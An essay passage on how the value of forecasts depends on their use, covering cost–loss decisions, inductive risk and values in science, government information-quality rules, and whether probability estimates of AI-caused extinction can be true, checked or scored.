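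Neither A nor B is a noisier version of the other. Frost follows each of A's forecasts at least 1.2% of the time, so no random reshuffling of them could produce B's 500 nights without any frost. B's forecasts never go above 20%, so they can't be reshuffled to produce a group of nights on which frost comes half the time. Blackwell's theorem therefore implies that A is better for some decisions and B for others, as the two growers found. A grower who can get both forecasts doesn't have to choose, since the pair is at least as useful as either one.

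QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* explains that when there are only two states, checking every threshold between 0 and 1 is enough to compare two sources. For a yes-or-no event, a source that is at least as good at every C/L is therefore at least as good for every decision, however complicated. The philosopher Alexander Pruss arrived at the same ordering by asking when one experiment is at least as good as another on every proper scoring rule, and then found that the idea goes back to Blackwell's 1953 paper (Pruss 2025).

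Blackwell's result also helps to explain Murphy's warning. A single score always ranks one forecaster above another or ties them, even when neither is better for every user. But if one forecaster does at least as well at every threshold, no user has a reason to prefer the other.

### What distortion costs

When two forecasters have different information, the less accurate one can therefore be more useful. This does not imply that forecasters can make their own information more useful by reporting numbers that differ from what they believe.

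Suppose B sorts the nights as before but says 0.5% instead of 20%, to avoid alarming people. The orchid grower then leaves her plants out every night and loses 100 trays, which raises her costs from $500 to $10,000. If B says 30% to be cautious, the orchid grower is unaffected, but the lettuce grower brings his plants in on 500 nights, which raises his costs from $400 to $500.

Relabelling B's two groups cannot help anyone who follows the cost–loss rule and takes the forecast at face value. The cheapest action within each group depends on how often frost comes, and a calibrated forecast equals that frequency. Foster and Hart prove this more generally. If people act on a series of forecasts as stated, their loss from not having chosen the best action for each forecast equals the calibration error, measured by the scoring rule that matches their decision. This loss is zero for every user when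 the forecasts are calibrated.

The guarantee covers only different versions of the same information. If A gave 45% on the 180 nights instead of 50%, A would no longer be calibrated, but the lettuce grower would still pay $220 with A and $400 with B. Someone who knows how a forecaster distorts the numbers can correct them, as a meteorologist can correct a rain gauge that always reads low, but cannot separate two groups that the forecaster has merged under one number.

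The exaggerated flood forecast worked because the residents would not have left if told to expect two metres of water. If they underestimated how dangerous that depth is, the forecasters made up for one false belief by creating another. But if the residents understood the danger and had strong reasons to stay, the forecasters replaced the residents' judgement about whether to leave with their own. The forecast could also have misled others who heard it. A hospital that could have kept its patients safe upstairs in a two-metre flood might have moved them by road unnecessarily.

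### Disputed costs, single events and shared decisions

The growers know their costs, but nobody can say as precisely what it would cost to lose a species of songbird. If one side in a dispute puts C/L at 1/4 and the other at 1/100, they will disagree about whether to hire A or B, even if they agree on every frequency in the table. So Funtowicz and Ravetz are right that people cannot always rank information without knowing its use. The model also assumes that protection works completely and that only the average cost matters. People who dislike risk, as in Titus's farm example, need a threshold lower than C/L.

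The growers also face the same choice 1,000 times, so they can count frosts and check whether 20% means one night in five. A town planning for the sea level in 2100 can still apply the rule to a single decision, but it has no such record and could learn little about the forecast from one outcome. A forecast of 20% scores 0.64 if the event happens and 0.04 if it does not, however well the forecaster judged the chances. A good average result is also of little use to someone whom the first loss would ruin.

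Even a good record does not show that a forecast is the best guide to a particular case. Jessica Hullman (2024), in *Calibration is sometimes sufficient for trusting predictions*, points out that calibration guarantees good decisions only for people who have no other information. A doctor may see something in a patient that is missing from a statistical model's data. The lettuce grower might notice that all the frosts in B's 20% group come on the 250 clear nights and none on the 250 cloudy ones. If he brought his plants in only on those clear nights, he would pay $250 instead of the $400 he pays when he relies on B's forecast alone. *Calibration and the Expert Problem* goes further and suggests that nobody can usefully define calibration or refinement without reference to the person making the decision.

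Levinstein also explicitly assumes that neither the action nor the belief changes the chance of the event. Bringing in a tray of lettuces does not affect the weather, but a public forecast that a bank will fail may lead its customers to withdraw their money and so cause the failure.

The model also has only one decision-maker. A town can build only one sea wall, and its residents differ in what they would pay and what they stand to lose. The cost–loss rule gives each resident a threshold, but it provides no way to choose which threshold the town should use. If one forecast is at least as good as another at every resident's threshold, the residents can agree to use it even if they still disagree about the wall.

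## Who sets the purpose, and what keeps it from distorting the findings

If the quality of information depends on its purpose, whoever sets the purpose partly decides how the information is judged. For example, a town with room for only one sea wall has to decide whose losses count before anyone can tell it which forecast to use. Philosophers have argued since the 1950s about how far such choices belong in science, and governments have written rules to stop them from distorting what scientists report.

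### How sure a scientist needs to be

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in "The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments" (1953) that scientists have to decide when the evidence is strong enough to accept or reject a hypothesis, because evidence never proves one completely. That decision depends on "how serious a mistake would be", which facts alone cannot settle. Rudner concluded that scientists therefore make value judgments as part of doing science, not only when they choose a topic or advise a government. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk, which is the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one.

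One of Rudner's examples is a manufacturer who tests a sample of belt buckles to find out whether the whole lot is sound. The reasoning behind the cost–loss model shows how the stakes set the standard. Let p be the probability that the lot is sound, a the cost of accepting a defective lot and b the cost of scrapping a sound one. Accepting costs (1 − p)a on average and scrapping costs pb, so the manufacturer should accept the lot when

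p > a/(a + b).

If the buckles will hold up trousers, accepting a bad lot might cost $1,000 in refunds, and scrapping a good lot might waste $1,000 of metal. Any probability above 50% that the lot is good is high enough to accept it. If the buckles are for seat belts and a bad lot would cause $1 million in injuries, the probability has to be above 99.9%. The same sample could justify accepting the lot for trousers but not for seat belts.

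Heather Douglas revived the argument in "Inductive Risk and Values in Science" (2000), using studies of whether dioxins cause cancer in laboratory animals. She pointed out that the risk of error arises well before anyone draws a conclusion. Toxicologists, for instance, have to choose a level of statistical significance. If a real effect would shift their result by two standard errors on average, a one-sided test that allows a 5% chance of a false alarm will miss the effect 36% of the time, and one that allows a 1% chance will miss it 63% of the time. Missing an effect leads to weak regulation and more illness, while a false alarm burdens industry needlessly, and no fact about dioxins determines which error is worse.

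Even counting tumours takes judgment. Pathologists examined one set of rat-liver slides in 1978, 1980 and 1990, and their counts differed.

### Leaving the decision to the user

Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses, because their job is to say how probable a hypothesis is and let other people decide what to do. He imagined a doctor deciding whether to give a polio vaccine to a child and a vet deciding whether to give it to a monkey. If the probability that the vaccine is free of active virus is 99%, the vet may go ahead while the doctor refuses, and both may be right. A scientist who simply accepted or rejected the hypothesis could not serve them both.

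This fits the case of the two growers, who could each apply their own threshold to a calibrated frost forecast. It also means scientists do not have to foresee every use of their work.

Rudner had anticipated the reply. He thought a scientist who reports a probability of 99% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 99%, and has to decide whether the evidence for that is good enough. Put this way, the rejoinder is not very convincing, because people can be 99% confident of something without first accepting a statement about their own confidence.

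The rejoinder is more convincing when applied to how the number is produced. A pathologist who has to decide whether a borderline growth is a tumour could in principle give a probability instead, and a statistician could carry that through the analysis. But a real study involves hundreds of such choices, and researchers make many of them without noticing. If one set of choices leads to 99.5% and another to 98%, a doctor who requires 99% will act differently depending on choices she never saw.

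Gregor Betz, who defends the ideal of value-free science, recommends that scientists hedge their claims until nobody could reasonably doubt them. The EPA did something like this when it published estimates of farm losses under two climate models, with and without the benefit of extra carbon dioxide. But hedging can also produce a forecast of 0 to 10 °C of warming, and scientists have to decide which mistakes matter in order to decide when to stop hedging. Jeffrey was right about what scientists should provide when they can, but he did not show that they can provide it without making any value judgments.

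### Douglas's limit

In *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009), Douglas proposed a limit to keep values from determining the findings. Scientists may use values to help decide how much evidence to require, but they may not treat values as evidence or use them to override it. A toxicologist who thinks illness is worse than a needless warning may warn people about dioxin on weaker evidence than she would normally want, but she may not use the fact that a ban would close a factory as a reason to conclude that dioxin is harmless.

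A value that only sets the standard of evidence matters less as evidence builds up, because strong evidence will meet any reasonable standard. But someone who believes dioxin is harmless because they want to protect a factory can go on believing it however many animal studies show that it is toxic.

The forecasters who expected two metres of water but announced three went beyond Douglas's limit, because they chose the number to get people out. They could have stayed within the limit by announcing a one-in-ten chance of three metres, if they believed that, and adding that this was reason enough to leave.

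The limit is easy to get around, however. Suppose a study leaves a 97% probability that a chemical causes cancer. An official who sees this result before choosing the standard of proof can call the chemical a carcinogen by requiring 95%, or call it unproven by requiring 99%, without treating a value as evidence. Fixing the standard beforehand prevents this, though a company that can guess what the evidence will show may still lobby for a standard slightly too strict for that evidence to meet.

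### Building values into the test

On Rudner's account, as Jeffrey noticed, a scientist could accept that a vaccine is free of live virus when thinking about monkeys and reject the same hypothesis when thinking about children. Lusk and Elliott, who extend Parker's idea of adequacy from models to hypotheses, remove this oddity by changing what the scientist assesses. They call "This lot of buckles is sound" a plain hypothesis. The scientist can instead ask whether it is adequate for making trouser belts and, separately, for making seat belts. She can answer yes to one and no to the other without contradicting herself, and her readers can see which consequences she had in mind.

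Lusk and Elliott also apply this to a dispute about whether values can ever "trump" accuracy. Kevin Elliott and Daniel McKaughan had described California's test of a quick method for assessing chemicals. The method made slightly more errors of both kinds than the standard one, but it was vastly faster. The standard method was so slow that many toxic chemicals stayed on the market while they waited for assessment.

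In a hypothetical set of 1,000 chemicals, 200 are toxic. The standard method is right 98% of the time and covers 20 chemicals a year, while a quicker one is right 93% of the time and covers 200. After five years, the standard method has identified about 20 toxic chemicals and mislabeled 2 harmless ones as toxic, while the quicker method has identified 186 and mislabeled 56.

On Lusk and Elliott's account, effective regulation requires a method that is both fast enough and accurate enough, so a regulator who picks the quick method has not put speed above accuracy. A method that passed half the toxic chemicals as safe might still be inadequate, however fast it was.

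Lusk and Elliott suggest that their account could bring defenders and critics of value-free science closer together. Defenders can hold that scientists assess only whether a claim of adequacy is true, and critics can hold that values help determine what the claim means. Lusk and Elliott expect critics to object that inductive risk will return, and it does, because someone still has to decide how sure to be that the quick method is adequate. Their account also works smoothly only when people agree on the purpose. They admit that "effective regulation" can be interpreted in different ways, and a chemical company and the people who live downwind of its plant are unlikely to choose the same interpretation.

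### The capture objection

Suppose a nuclear plant leaks into an estuary, and the ministry responsible for the plant commissions a leaflet to reassure the public. One draft gives only the average dose of radiation, which is tiny. Another adds that families who live on local shellfish may receive twenty times as much. Every figure in both drafts is correct. If quality means fitness for the ministry's purpose, the first draft is better information because it reassures more people.

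The first draft of the leaflet can mislead even if no one lies and the scientists' measurements are perfect. If fitness for purpose is the only standard, a reviewer who objects will be told that misleading readers is a fault only if it interferes with the leaflet's function, and here it helps. A reviewer who cares about truth can ask whether the leaflet leaves the shellfish eaters with a false belief about their own dose. The answer does not depend on who paid for the leaflet, and a fisherman with no money or influence can use it against a minister. If he could appeal only to fitness for purpose, he would first have to win an argument with the people who set the purpose about what it should have been.

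Anne Glover, a former chief scientific adviser to the president of the European Commission, complained that evidence-based policy too often turns into its opposite, "policy based evidence". She wanted a stricter separation between the people who gather evidence and those who make policy. *The fallacy of evidence based policy* (2015) rejects that remedy, on the ground that facts and values cannot be separated so cleanly. But separating the people may help even if nobody can fully separate facts from values, since those who gather evidence can have values of their own and still not work for the policymakers who use it.

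The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's own scientific service, shows how hard the separation is to achieve. *Post-normal institutional identities* (Guimarães Pereira and Saltelli, 2017) compares two of the centre's mission statements. In 2002 the centre promised "customer-driven" support for policy and independence from private and national interests. By 2013 it had dropped the word "customer", but it promised to provide independent evidence while working closely with the Commission's policy departments.

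### Who judges the purpose

In post-normal science, reviewers assess a study's purpose along with the study itself, a check that adequacy-for-purpose lacks. Kønig, Børsen and Emmeche (2017), in *The ethos of post-normal science*, reviewed the norms in an archive of 397 documents and described the goal as information fit for "sustainable decision-making". They expect an extended peer community to notice when experts have correctly answered the wrong question. Guimarães Pereira and Saltelli give the example of genetically modified food. Its supporters point to evidence that it is safe to eat, but a European study found that safety was not prominent among citizens' concerns. People asked who would benefit, who had decided to develop the crops, and whether regulators could stand up to large companies.

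Reviewers who assess purposes could reject the ministry's, but they would need a reason. Calming people is often a good purpose, since people can die in a panic. The leaflet is wrong because it calms the shellfish eaters by leaving them mistaken about their own risk, so the best criticism of its purpose relies on truth. Building "sustainable" into the goal doesn't avoid the problem. Many people would welcome that purpose, but a critic could say that it only puts a different party in charge.

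The other reply is that affected people take part. If the shellfish eaters had helped review the leaflet, they would have asked about shellfish. But participants bring purposes of their own. A fishing cooperative afraid of losing customers might also prefer the first draft, and Funtowicz and Ravetz themselves worried about activists who treat scientists as "hired guns".

People also differ in how much they can influence the result. Kovacic and Biggeri report Strumińska-Kutra and Scholl's (2022) criticism that post-normal science lacks effective ways to detect and cope with power. Institutions that expect science to be neutral may resist participation, and researchers seldom examine their own power over the process. The most serious problem for the reply to the capture objection is that the strongest members of an extended peer community may get their way while the process makes the outcome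 look democratic. A ministry could then present its leaflet as the result of consultation.

Adding more experts may not help the weaker side. *The fallacy of evidence based policy* quotes Daniel Sarewitz, who argues that when each side brings its own experts, the experts cancel each other out and the stronger interests prevail "just as they would have without the science".

A study of pollution and disease in Valle del Serchio, in Tuscany, used a more practical safeguard. According to Kovacic and Biggeri, before the study ended, the researchers and residents discussed how to interpret the possible results and what each would mean for policy. The researchers knew that residents often suspect local institutions of twisting results to fit policies they have already chosen. Like a standard of evidence fixed in advance, this discussion makes it harder for anyone to change the purpose after seeing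 the findings. Weaker participants can also refer back to it later, though it does not make them equal to the others.

### The US Information Quality guidelines

A written rule can protect people who lack power if it requires accuracy regardless of what the commissioner wants. The main American rule began as a rider to a spending bill. According to the Center for Effective Government's *Background on Data Quality Guidelines*, a member of the House Appropriations Committee added the rider at the last second, and Congress held no hearings or floor debate on it. The rider directed the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the president's executive office, to write standards for the information that federal agencies publish.

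OMB's *Guidelines for Ensuring and Maximizing the Quality, Objectivity, Utility, and Integrity* (2002) defined quality as a combination of utility, objectivity and integrity. Utility is usefulness to the intended users, including the public. Objectivity means that the information is accurate, reliable and unbiased, and that the agency presents it accurately, clearly and completely. Integrity means security against tampering, not honesty.

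An American agency that issued the reassuring leaflet would fall short of the standards of "utility" and "objectivity". Utility requires an agency to consider how the public would use the information, as well as how the agency itself would. Objectivity sometimes requires it to publish further information to avoid misleading readers, and here that would include the dose from shellfish.

Accuracy is therefore a separate requirement, and usefulness cannot make up for a lack of it. The level of accuracy an agency needs is more flexible. OMB told agencies to weigh the benefits of higher quality against its costs, to hold more important information to a higher standard, and to consider how soon people need it. Agencies may also waive the standards temporarily in urgent situations, such as an imminent threat to public health. Since urgency is one of the four conditions of post-normal science, this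 waiver may apply in some of the cases Funtowicz and Ravetz had in mind.

OMB also wanted influential results to be reproducible, meaning that someone who reanalysed the same data with the same methods would get much the same answer. Nordhaus's table would pass that test, right down to the decimals, but checking the arithmetic doesn't test the assumptions behind it.

Affected people can ask an agency to correct its information and appeal if it refuses. This gives outsiders some of the role that Funtowicz and Ravetz wanted for them, but it favours those who can afford to use it. Guimarães Pereira and Saltelli describe how industry, in its battles with regulators over the law, tried hard to amplify uncertainty and so prevent stricter standards. A company can pay consultants to contest every assumption in a risk assessment, which a family living beside its plant usually cannot do.

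### The 2025 order on "gold standard science"

On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Restoring Gold Standard Science* (2025), with the stated aim of rebuilding trust in federal science. Few scientists would object to its requirements, which are that science be reproducible, transparent and collaborative, that errors and uncertainty be reported, that assumptions be questioned, that hypotheses be falsifiable, that peer review be unbiased, that negative results be accepted, and that there be no conflicts of interest.

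The order lists "fitness for purpose" as one consideration in weighing a study, alongside its design, replicability, peer review and the reliability of its data. Accuracy is not one of the order's nine criteria, which mostly describe how to do research. But other clauses forbid falsification and require agencies to report results in line with the analysis, including its uncertainty, so usefulness does not excuse inaccuracy. However, an agency head can ask OMB to waive any requirement for good cause, and can decide alone whether the order applies to national security work.

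Supporters see the order as overdue. In *Restoring Gold Standard Science executive order directly confronts the reproducibility crisis*, Marlo Lewis of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, calls it "a sea-change in national policy". The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, presented the principles as ones it already followed. *Leading in Gold Standard Science* (2025), its plan, defines reproducibility as independent researchers reaching consistent results by several methods. This standard is much harder to meet than OMB's, and meeting it is much better evidence that a finding is true.

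One clause deals with inductive risk. Agencies must be open about how likely their scenarios are, a requirement Jeffrey would have approved of. But they should rely on "highly unlikely and overly precautionary" scenarios only where the law requires it or where such scenarios are otherwise pertinent. The order cites a federal fisheries agency that used a worst-case projection for North Atlantic right whales, although it thought the projection "very likely" wrong. A court later overturned the agency's opinion.

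Presenting a worst case as a forecast is misleading, so the order's objection to it is justified. But precautions against an unlikely event can still be sensible, as the orchid grower's were, so probability alone doesn't show whether a precaution is excessive. The exception for "pertinent" scenarios allows for such cases, but the order contains no guidance on how to recognise them.

Most of the criticism concerns who enforces the rules. Each agency head must put a "senior appointee" in charge of investigating alleged violations and correcting scientific information. The term covers people appointed by the president and other senior officials from outside the career civil service. The order allows but does not require them to consult scientific experts when setting up the process. Unless the law provides otherwise, this process is the only way to deal with violations.

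Thousands of people signed an open letter against the executive order on "gold standard science", as Tollefson and Garisto (2025) reported in *Trump's call for 'gold standard science' prompts outcry*. FABBS, a federation of behavioural science societies, pointed out in *Executive Order 'Restoring Gold Standard Science'* (2025) that the order does nothing to prevent political interference before findings come out. *Letter to President Trump Re Restoring Gold Standard Science*, from the office of Representative Paul Tonko, objected that political staff could "correct" scientific work unilaterally.

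An article in the journal *AGU Advances*, *The Executive Order "Restoring Gold Standard Science" is Dangerous for America* (2025), calls the order unconstitutional and compares it to censorship in Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union. The order does not authorise anyone to punish accurate science. It lets the appointee refer a violation for discipline only if it also breaches other agency policies, and it tells agencies to protect employees from efforts to deter alternative scientific opinions. The critics' stronger point is that the appointee, who owes the job to the administration, decides what counts as a violation. Requiring accuracy gives little protection if the person who judges it has an interest in the finding.

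Later events at the EPA give the worry some support. Graham (2026) reports in *EPA's research efforts are swayed by administration priorities, official says* that a unit within the Administrator's office has replaced the agency's formerly independent research office. This change is not evidence that anyone has altered a finding, and even Douglas allows values to influence which questions scientists study. But if an agency never studies a hazard, it won't produce inconvenient findings about it.

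### The UK's Aqua Book

*The AQuA Book*, the British government's guide for its analysts, comes closest to the language of post-normal science. The current edition (2025) defines quality analysis as analysis "fit for the purpose it was commissioned to meet" and adds that it should be accurate, appropriately assured, evidenced, proportionate to its effect, adequately communicated, documented and "accepted by its commissioners".

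Accuracy is a separate item on the list, so analysis that pleases the minister but gets the numbers wrong does not meet the definition. But accuracy comes under "should", which the book uses for advice that analysts may depart from if they explain why, rather than "shall", which it uses for requirements. The book also lets analysts adjust their checks to the importance of the decision and the time available. It advises but does not require them to report any limitations that result from running out of time.

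One mandatory rule is that whoever formally checks the analysis must be independent of whoever did it. This is a good way to catch mistakes, but it protects less against capture. The guide allows one person to fill several roles in quick or simple work, as long as the analyst and the checker are different people, so the official who commissioned the work could also check it.

The guide is stronger on openness about mistakes. When the Department for Education made an error in its school funding allocations for 2024–25, it reviewed what had gone wrong and published an independent review. The reviewers could identify a mistake because the funding formula determined the correct allocations, whatever the department would have preferred.

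### Serviceable truth

Sheila Jasanoff proposed a less formal standard in *The Fifth Branch* (1990), her study of scientific advisers to American regulators. She argued that regulators need "serviceable truth". This is knowledge that passes tests of scientific acceptability and supports a reasoned decision, while assuring people exposed to a risk that nobody has sacrificed their interests "on the altar of an impossible scientific certainty".

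Under this standard, regulators need science that is both acceptable and useful, so they cannot give up scientific acceptability to gain usefulness. They can give up certainty, which lets them act before the science is complete. The standard also protects the people at risk rather than the official who commissioned the work. The first draft of the leaflet would reassure the shellfish eaters without giving them good reason to think that anyone had looked after their interests.

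Scientific acceptability is not quite the same as truth, since many doctors once wrongly accepted that pellagra was an infection. A regulator following Jasanoff's standard could have made the same mistake, but could not have justified keeping the infection theory after Goldberger's evidence had discredited it, even if blaming germs was cheaper than improving poor people's diets.

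## Whether an AI risk estimate can be true or false

Joseph Goldberger could discredit the infection theory of pellagra because the disease either was an infection or was not. It is less clear what could discredit the claim "there is a 10% chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100". If people are still alive in 2101, the speaker can reply that they gave survival a 90% chance. Whether the claim can be false depends on which of at least four things the speaker means by it.

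### Four things the sentence may mean

| What the speaker means | What would make it true | How anyone could check |
|---|---|---|
| An objective chance | The world as it stands has a one-in-ten tendency to end up with AI causing extinction by 2100 | Repeated trials, or a well-tested theory of the process |
| The probability the evidence supports | The available evidence justifies 10% confidence | Going through the evidence and the reasoning |
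| The speaker's degree of belief | The speaker is 10% confident | Asking the speaker, or seeing what they would bet |
| A model's output | The model gives 10% on its assumptions | Running the model again |

The claim that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 is different from all four of these, and its truth depends only on whether that happens. An estimate of 10% can be right in any of the four senses whether or not it does.

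Radioactive atoms are the standard example of objective chance. An atom of carbon-11 has a 50% chance of decaying within about 20 minutes, and physicists can confirm this by watching many identical atoms. The chance that AI will cause human extinction cannot be checked this way, because there is only one Earth. Aircraft engineers also lack identical trials, but they have long records of similar parts, and American regulators expect them to keep the chance of a catastrophic failure below one in a billion per flight-hour. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that work on keeping advanced AI compatible with human values cannot adopt such a figure, since it lacks "actuarial base-rate data, well-defined failure modes, and stationary dynamics". Without stationary dynamics, the process keeps changing. If extinction has an objective chance, a treaty in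 2030 might lower it, so that an estimate of 10% was true in 2026 and false in 2031. Someone who doubts that a single event shaped by human decisions has an objective chance at all will think that no such estimate is true.

A doctor who gives a patient a 10% chance of having a disease usually means that the symptoms and test results justify that much confidence, since the patient already has it or does not. If an AI risk estimate is meant in this way, a critic can show that it is wrong without waiting for 2100, for example by showing that the forecaster overlooked an important study or counted one argument twice. But no agreed method turns such mixed evidence into one number. The evidence might rule out both 0.0001% and 99% without favouring 10% over 5%, in which case "10%" is too precise. The right figure also depends on what evidence the forecaster has, so an engineer who has seen a company's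 unpublished tests may be justified in giving a different figure from an outsider.

If the sentence reports the speaker's confidence, it is much easier to get right, but it tells the listener less about AI. One person can report 10% and another 0.1% without contradicting each other, because both may be describing their own confidence correctly. Bets are a common way to measure confidence, but someone who bets on human extinction could never collect the winnings. A listener can still check whether a set of beliefs is consistent, though consistent beliefs can be badly mistaken. To be consistent, anyone who gives AI a 10% chance of killing everybody by 2100 must give a 10% chance or higher to it killing at least a tenth of humanity by then.

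Finally, suppose a simple model multiplies three probabilities: 80% that people build AI far more capable than themselves by 2100, 50% that they then lose control of it, and 25% that everyone dies as a result. The product, 10%, is correct, like Nordhaus's addition, so a critic would dispute the inputs. These are probabilities too, so the critic has to ask whether each one represents a chance, a judgement of the evidence or somebody's belief.

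### Why nobody can score the estimate

Extinction happens at most once, so nobody can build up a record of forecasting it as weather forecasters do with frost. Suppose one forecaster puts the risk of extinction over a century at 10%, another puts it at 1%, and humanity survives. The first gave survival a probability of 0.90 and the second 0.99, a ratio of only 1.1. An observer who had thought them equally likely to be right should now favour the lower estimate by 52% to 48%. Humanity would have to survive more than thirty such centuries before the observer should favour the lower estimate by 20 to 1.

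The 2100 date is also a problem, because most of today's forecasters will be dead by then and governments will have to decide what to do about AI long before it.

The worst difficulty is that if AI causes extinction, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. The Brier score normally rewards honesty because a forecaster who understates a risk gets a worse score if the event happens. For extinction, the only score anyone can receive is the one for survival, which is p² for a forecast of p and is lowest when p is zero. A forecaster who believed the risk was 10% would therefore expect a score of 0.01 for saying so and a perfect score of 0 for denying any risk. The accident at Three Mile Island could discredit an estimate of one in a million because people were around afterwards to draw the lesson.

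### Scoring the same people on nearer questions

One substitute is to score people on questions that resolve soon, then give more weight to the long-range estimates of those who did well. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, a research proposal, called for tournaments that would hold forecasters accountable for short-term accuracy and test ways to advance long-term debates. It argued that such debates tend to stall because "we lack reliable ways to weigh clashing claims".

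The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament of this sort, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. It included 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accuracy on questions that resolve within about two years. Participants made forecasts, exchanged arguments in teams and could then revise their numbers, and the organisers offered money for persuading others. The institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* and the discussion beneath it give the results for 2100, in which catastrophe means the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years.

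| By 2100 | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Human extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% |

The two groups' estimates of AI risk, 3% and 0.38%, differed by a factor of about eight. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion did not materially change either group's view. As the title implies, the estimates are degrees of belief, so both can be honest. If they are read as claims about what the evidence supports, they conflict, unless the evidence is too vague to choose between them or the groups were still relying on different evidence.

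The figures are uncertain even as a record of what people believe. In a companion survey, members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when asked for odds instead of a percentage. An employee of the institute thought this would have affected the tournament less, since most of the experts already held considered views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but nobody had tested it on either group. The experts were also not a random sample of their fields. About 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and the movement has a strong interest in existential risk. About half of the experts dropped out.

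By September 2025, the institute knew the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. It published its findings in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Both groups had underestimated AI. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| What AI systems achieved | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
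| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If these were four independent tests, they would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four depended on how fast AI was improving, and someone who misjudged that would probably get all four wrong. Treated as a single test, they favour the experts by between 2 and 4 to 1.

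The experts did worse on other subjects, such as the cost of green hydrogen in 2024. They expected $3.50 a kilogram and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Over all the questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate, and neither beat a simple forecast that nothing would change. This is partly because many questions were about rare events that did not happen. A forecaster who always denied that extinction would happen would get a good score for the same reason.

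The institute then checked whether accuracy on these questions was correlated with views about the long-term risks. The correlations were close to zero for each risk, so a reader could not use the forecasters' accuracy so far to judge whether 3% or 0.38% was the better estimate.

More results may help, and another batch of questions resolves in 2030. However, even a strong correlation would bear on only part of the risk estimate, because the AI questions tested whether people could foresee what AI would be able to do. In the three-step model, that is relevant to the 80% chance that people build very capable AI, but hardly relevant to whether they would lose control of it or whether anyone would survive. Someone could be excellent at predicting test scores but very bad at judging the last two steps.

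### What newer surveys measure

Later surveys have asked larger panels more precise questions, but the disagreement remains. For *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The concerned group put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent study of separate AI risks. It reports a survey of 272 experts from 37 countries, conducted in three rounds between September and November 2025. The survey used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may then change their own. For each AI risk they knew about from a list of 24, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels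 of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the next five years. They did this once assuming that governments and companies would carry on as usual, and again assuming that they would take practical, cost-effective precautions.

The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome if things carried on as usual. AI with dangerous capabilities had the highest estimate, 21.5%, followed closely by AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks. With precautions, the estimate for dangerous capabilities fell to 12%. These figures are far above those from the 2022 tournament, but the panel used a much milder definition of "catastrophic", which covered more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy. An expert could therefore expect a ruinous cyberattack and still think extinction almost impossible.

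Saeri and colleagues state in a footnote that their numbers "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". The study's summary page, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, is worded less carefully. According to one heading, 18 of the 24 risk areas "carry ≥10% probability of catastrophic outcomes", which presents the probability as a property of the risks themselves, although the sentence below it attributes the judgement to experts.

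The 95% interval around the 21.5%, from 16.9% to 26.4%, is also easy to misread. It shows how much the panel's average might have varied with a different sample of similar experts. If they all shared a mistaken assumption, recruiting more of them would narrow the interval without correcting the assumption. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the panel had no record of accurate forecasting, and that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry about it more than their peers do.

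Readers also cannot add the risks up. If 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. If the same few disasters accounted for all 18 risks, the combined chance might be little higher than the largest single estimate. Saeri and colleagues did not ask about the combined risk, and they warn readers not to infer it.

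By late 2030, we will be able to check whether any of these catastrophes has happened. But the higher figures apply only if nobody takes new precautions. If governments do act and no catastrophe follows, we will never be able to test those figures.

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which repeatedly surveys experts, superforecasters and the public, also attaches conditions to some of its questions. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes a round held in May and June 2026. The median expert put the chance of AI killing more than a tenth of humanity within some five-year period by 2100 at 2% if AI progress to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Someone who accepted both figures, and thought those two cases equally likely and the only ones possible, would put the overall risk at 6%. A newspaper that printed "experts see 10% risk of AI catastrophe"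 would have left out the condition that progress is rapid.

Some of the panel's questions are easier to score. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion in damage. The superforecasters said 70% and the public 35%. People will still be alive to see which group was closer, but a single outcome will again be weak evidence of whether 62% or 70% was the better forecast.

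The institute found another way to get an answer about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI that outperforms most professionals at nearly all non-physical work. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the institute asked how likely it was that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. The median expert said 80%. A vote can settle that question, but the forecast would come true even if the majority were wrong about AGI. This difference is easy to miss. The institute had to correct *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement of the panel, after misreporting answers about what the panel would later say.

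A single median also doesn't show how unsure the panel is. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that about half the variation in expert forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

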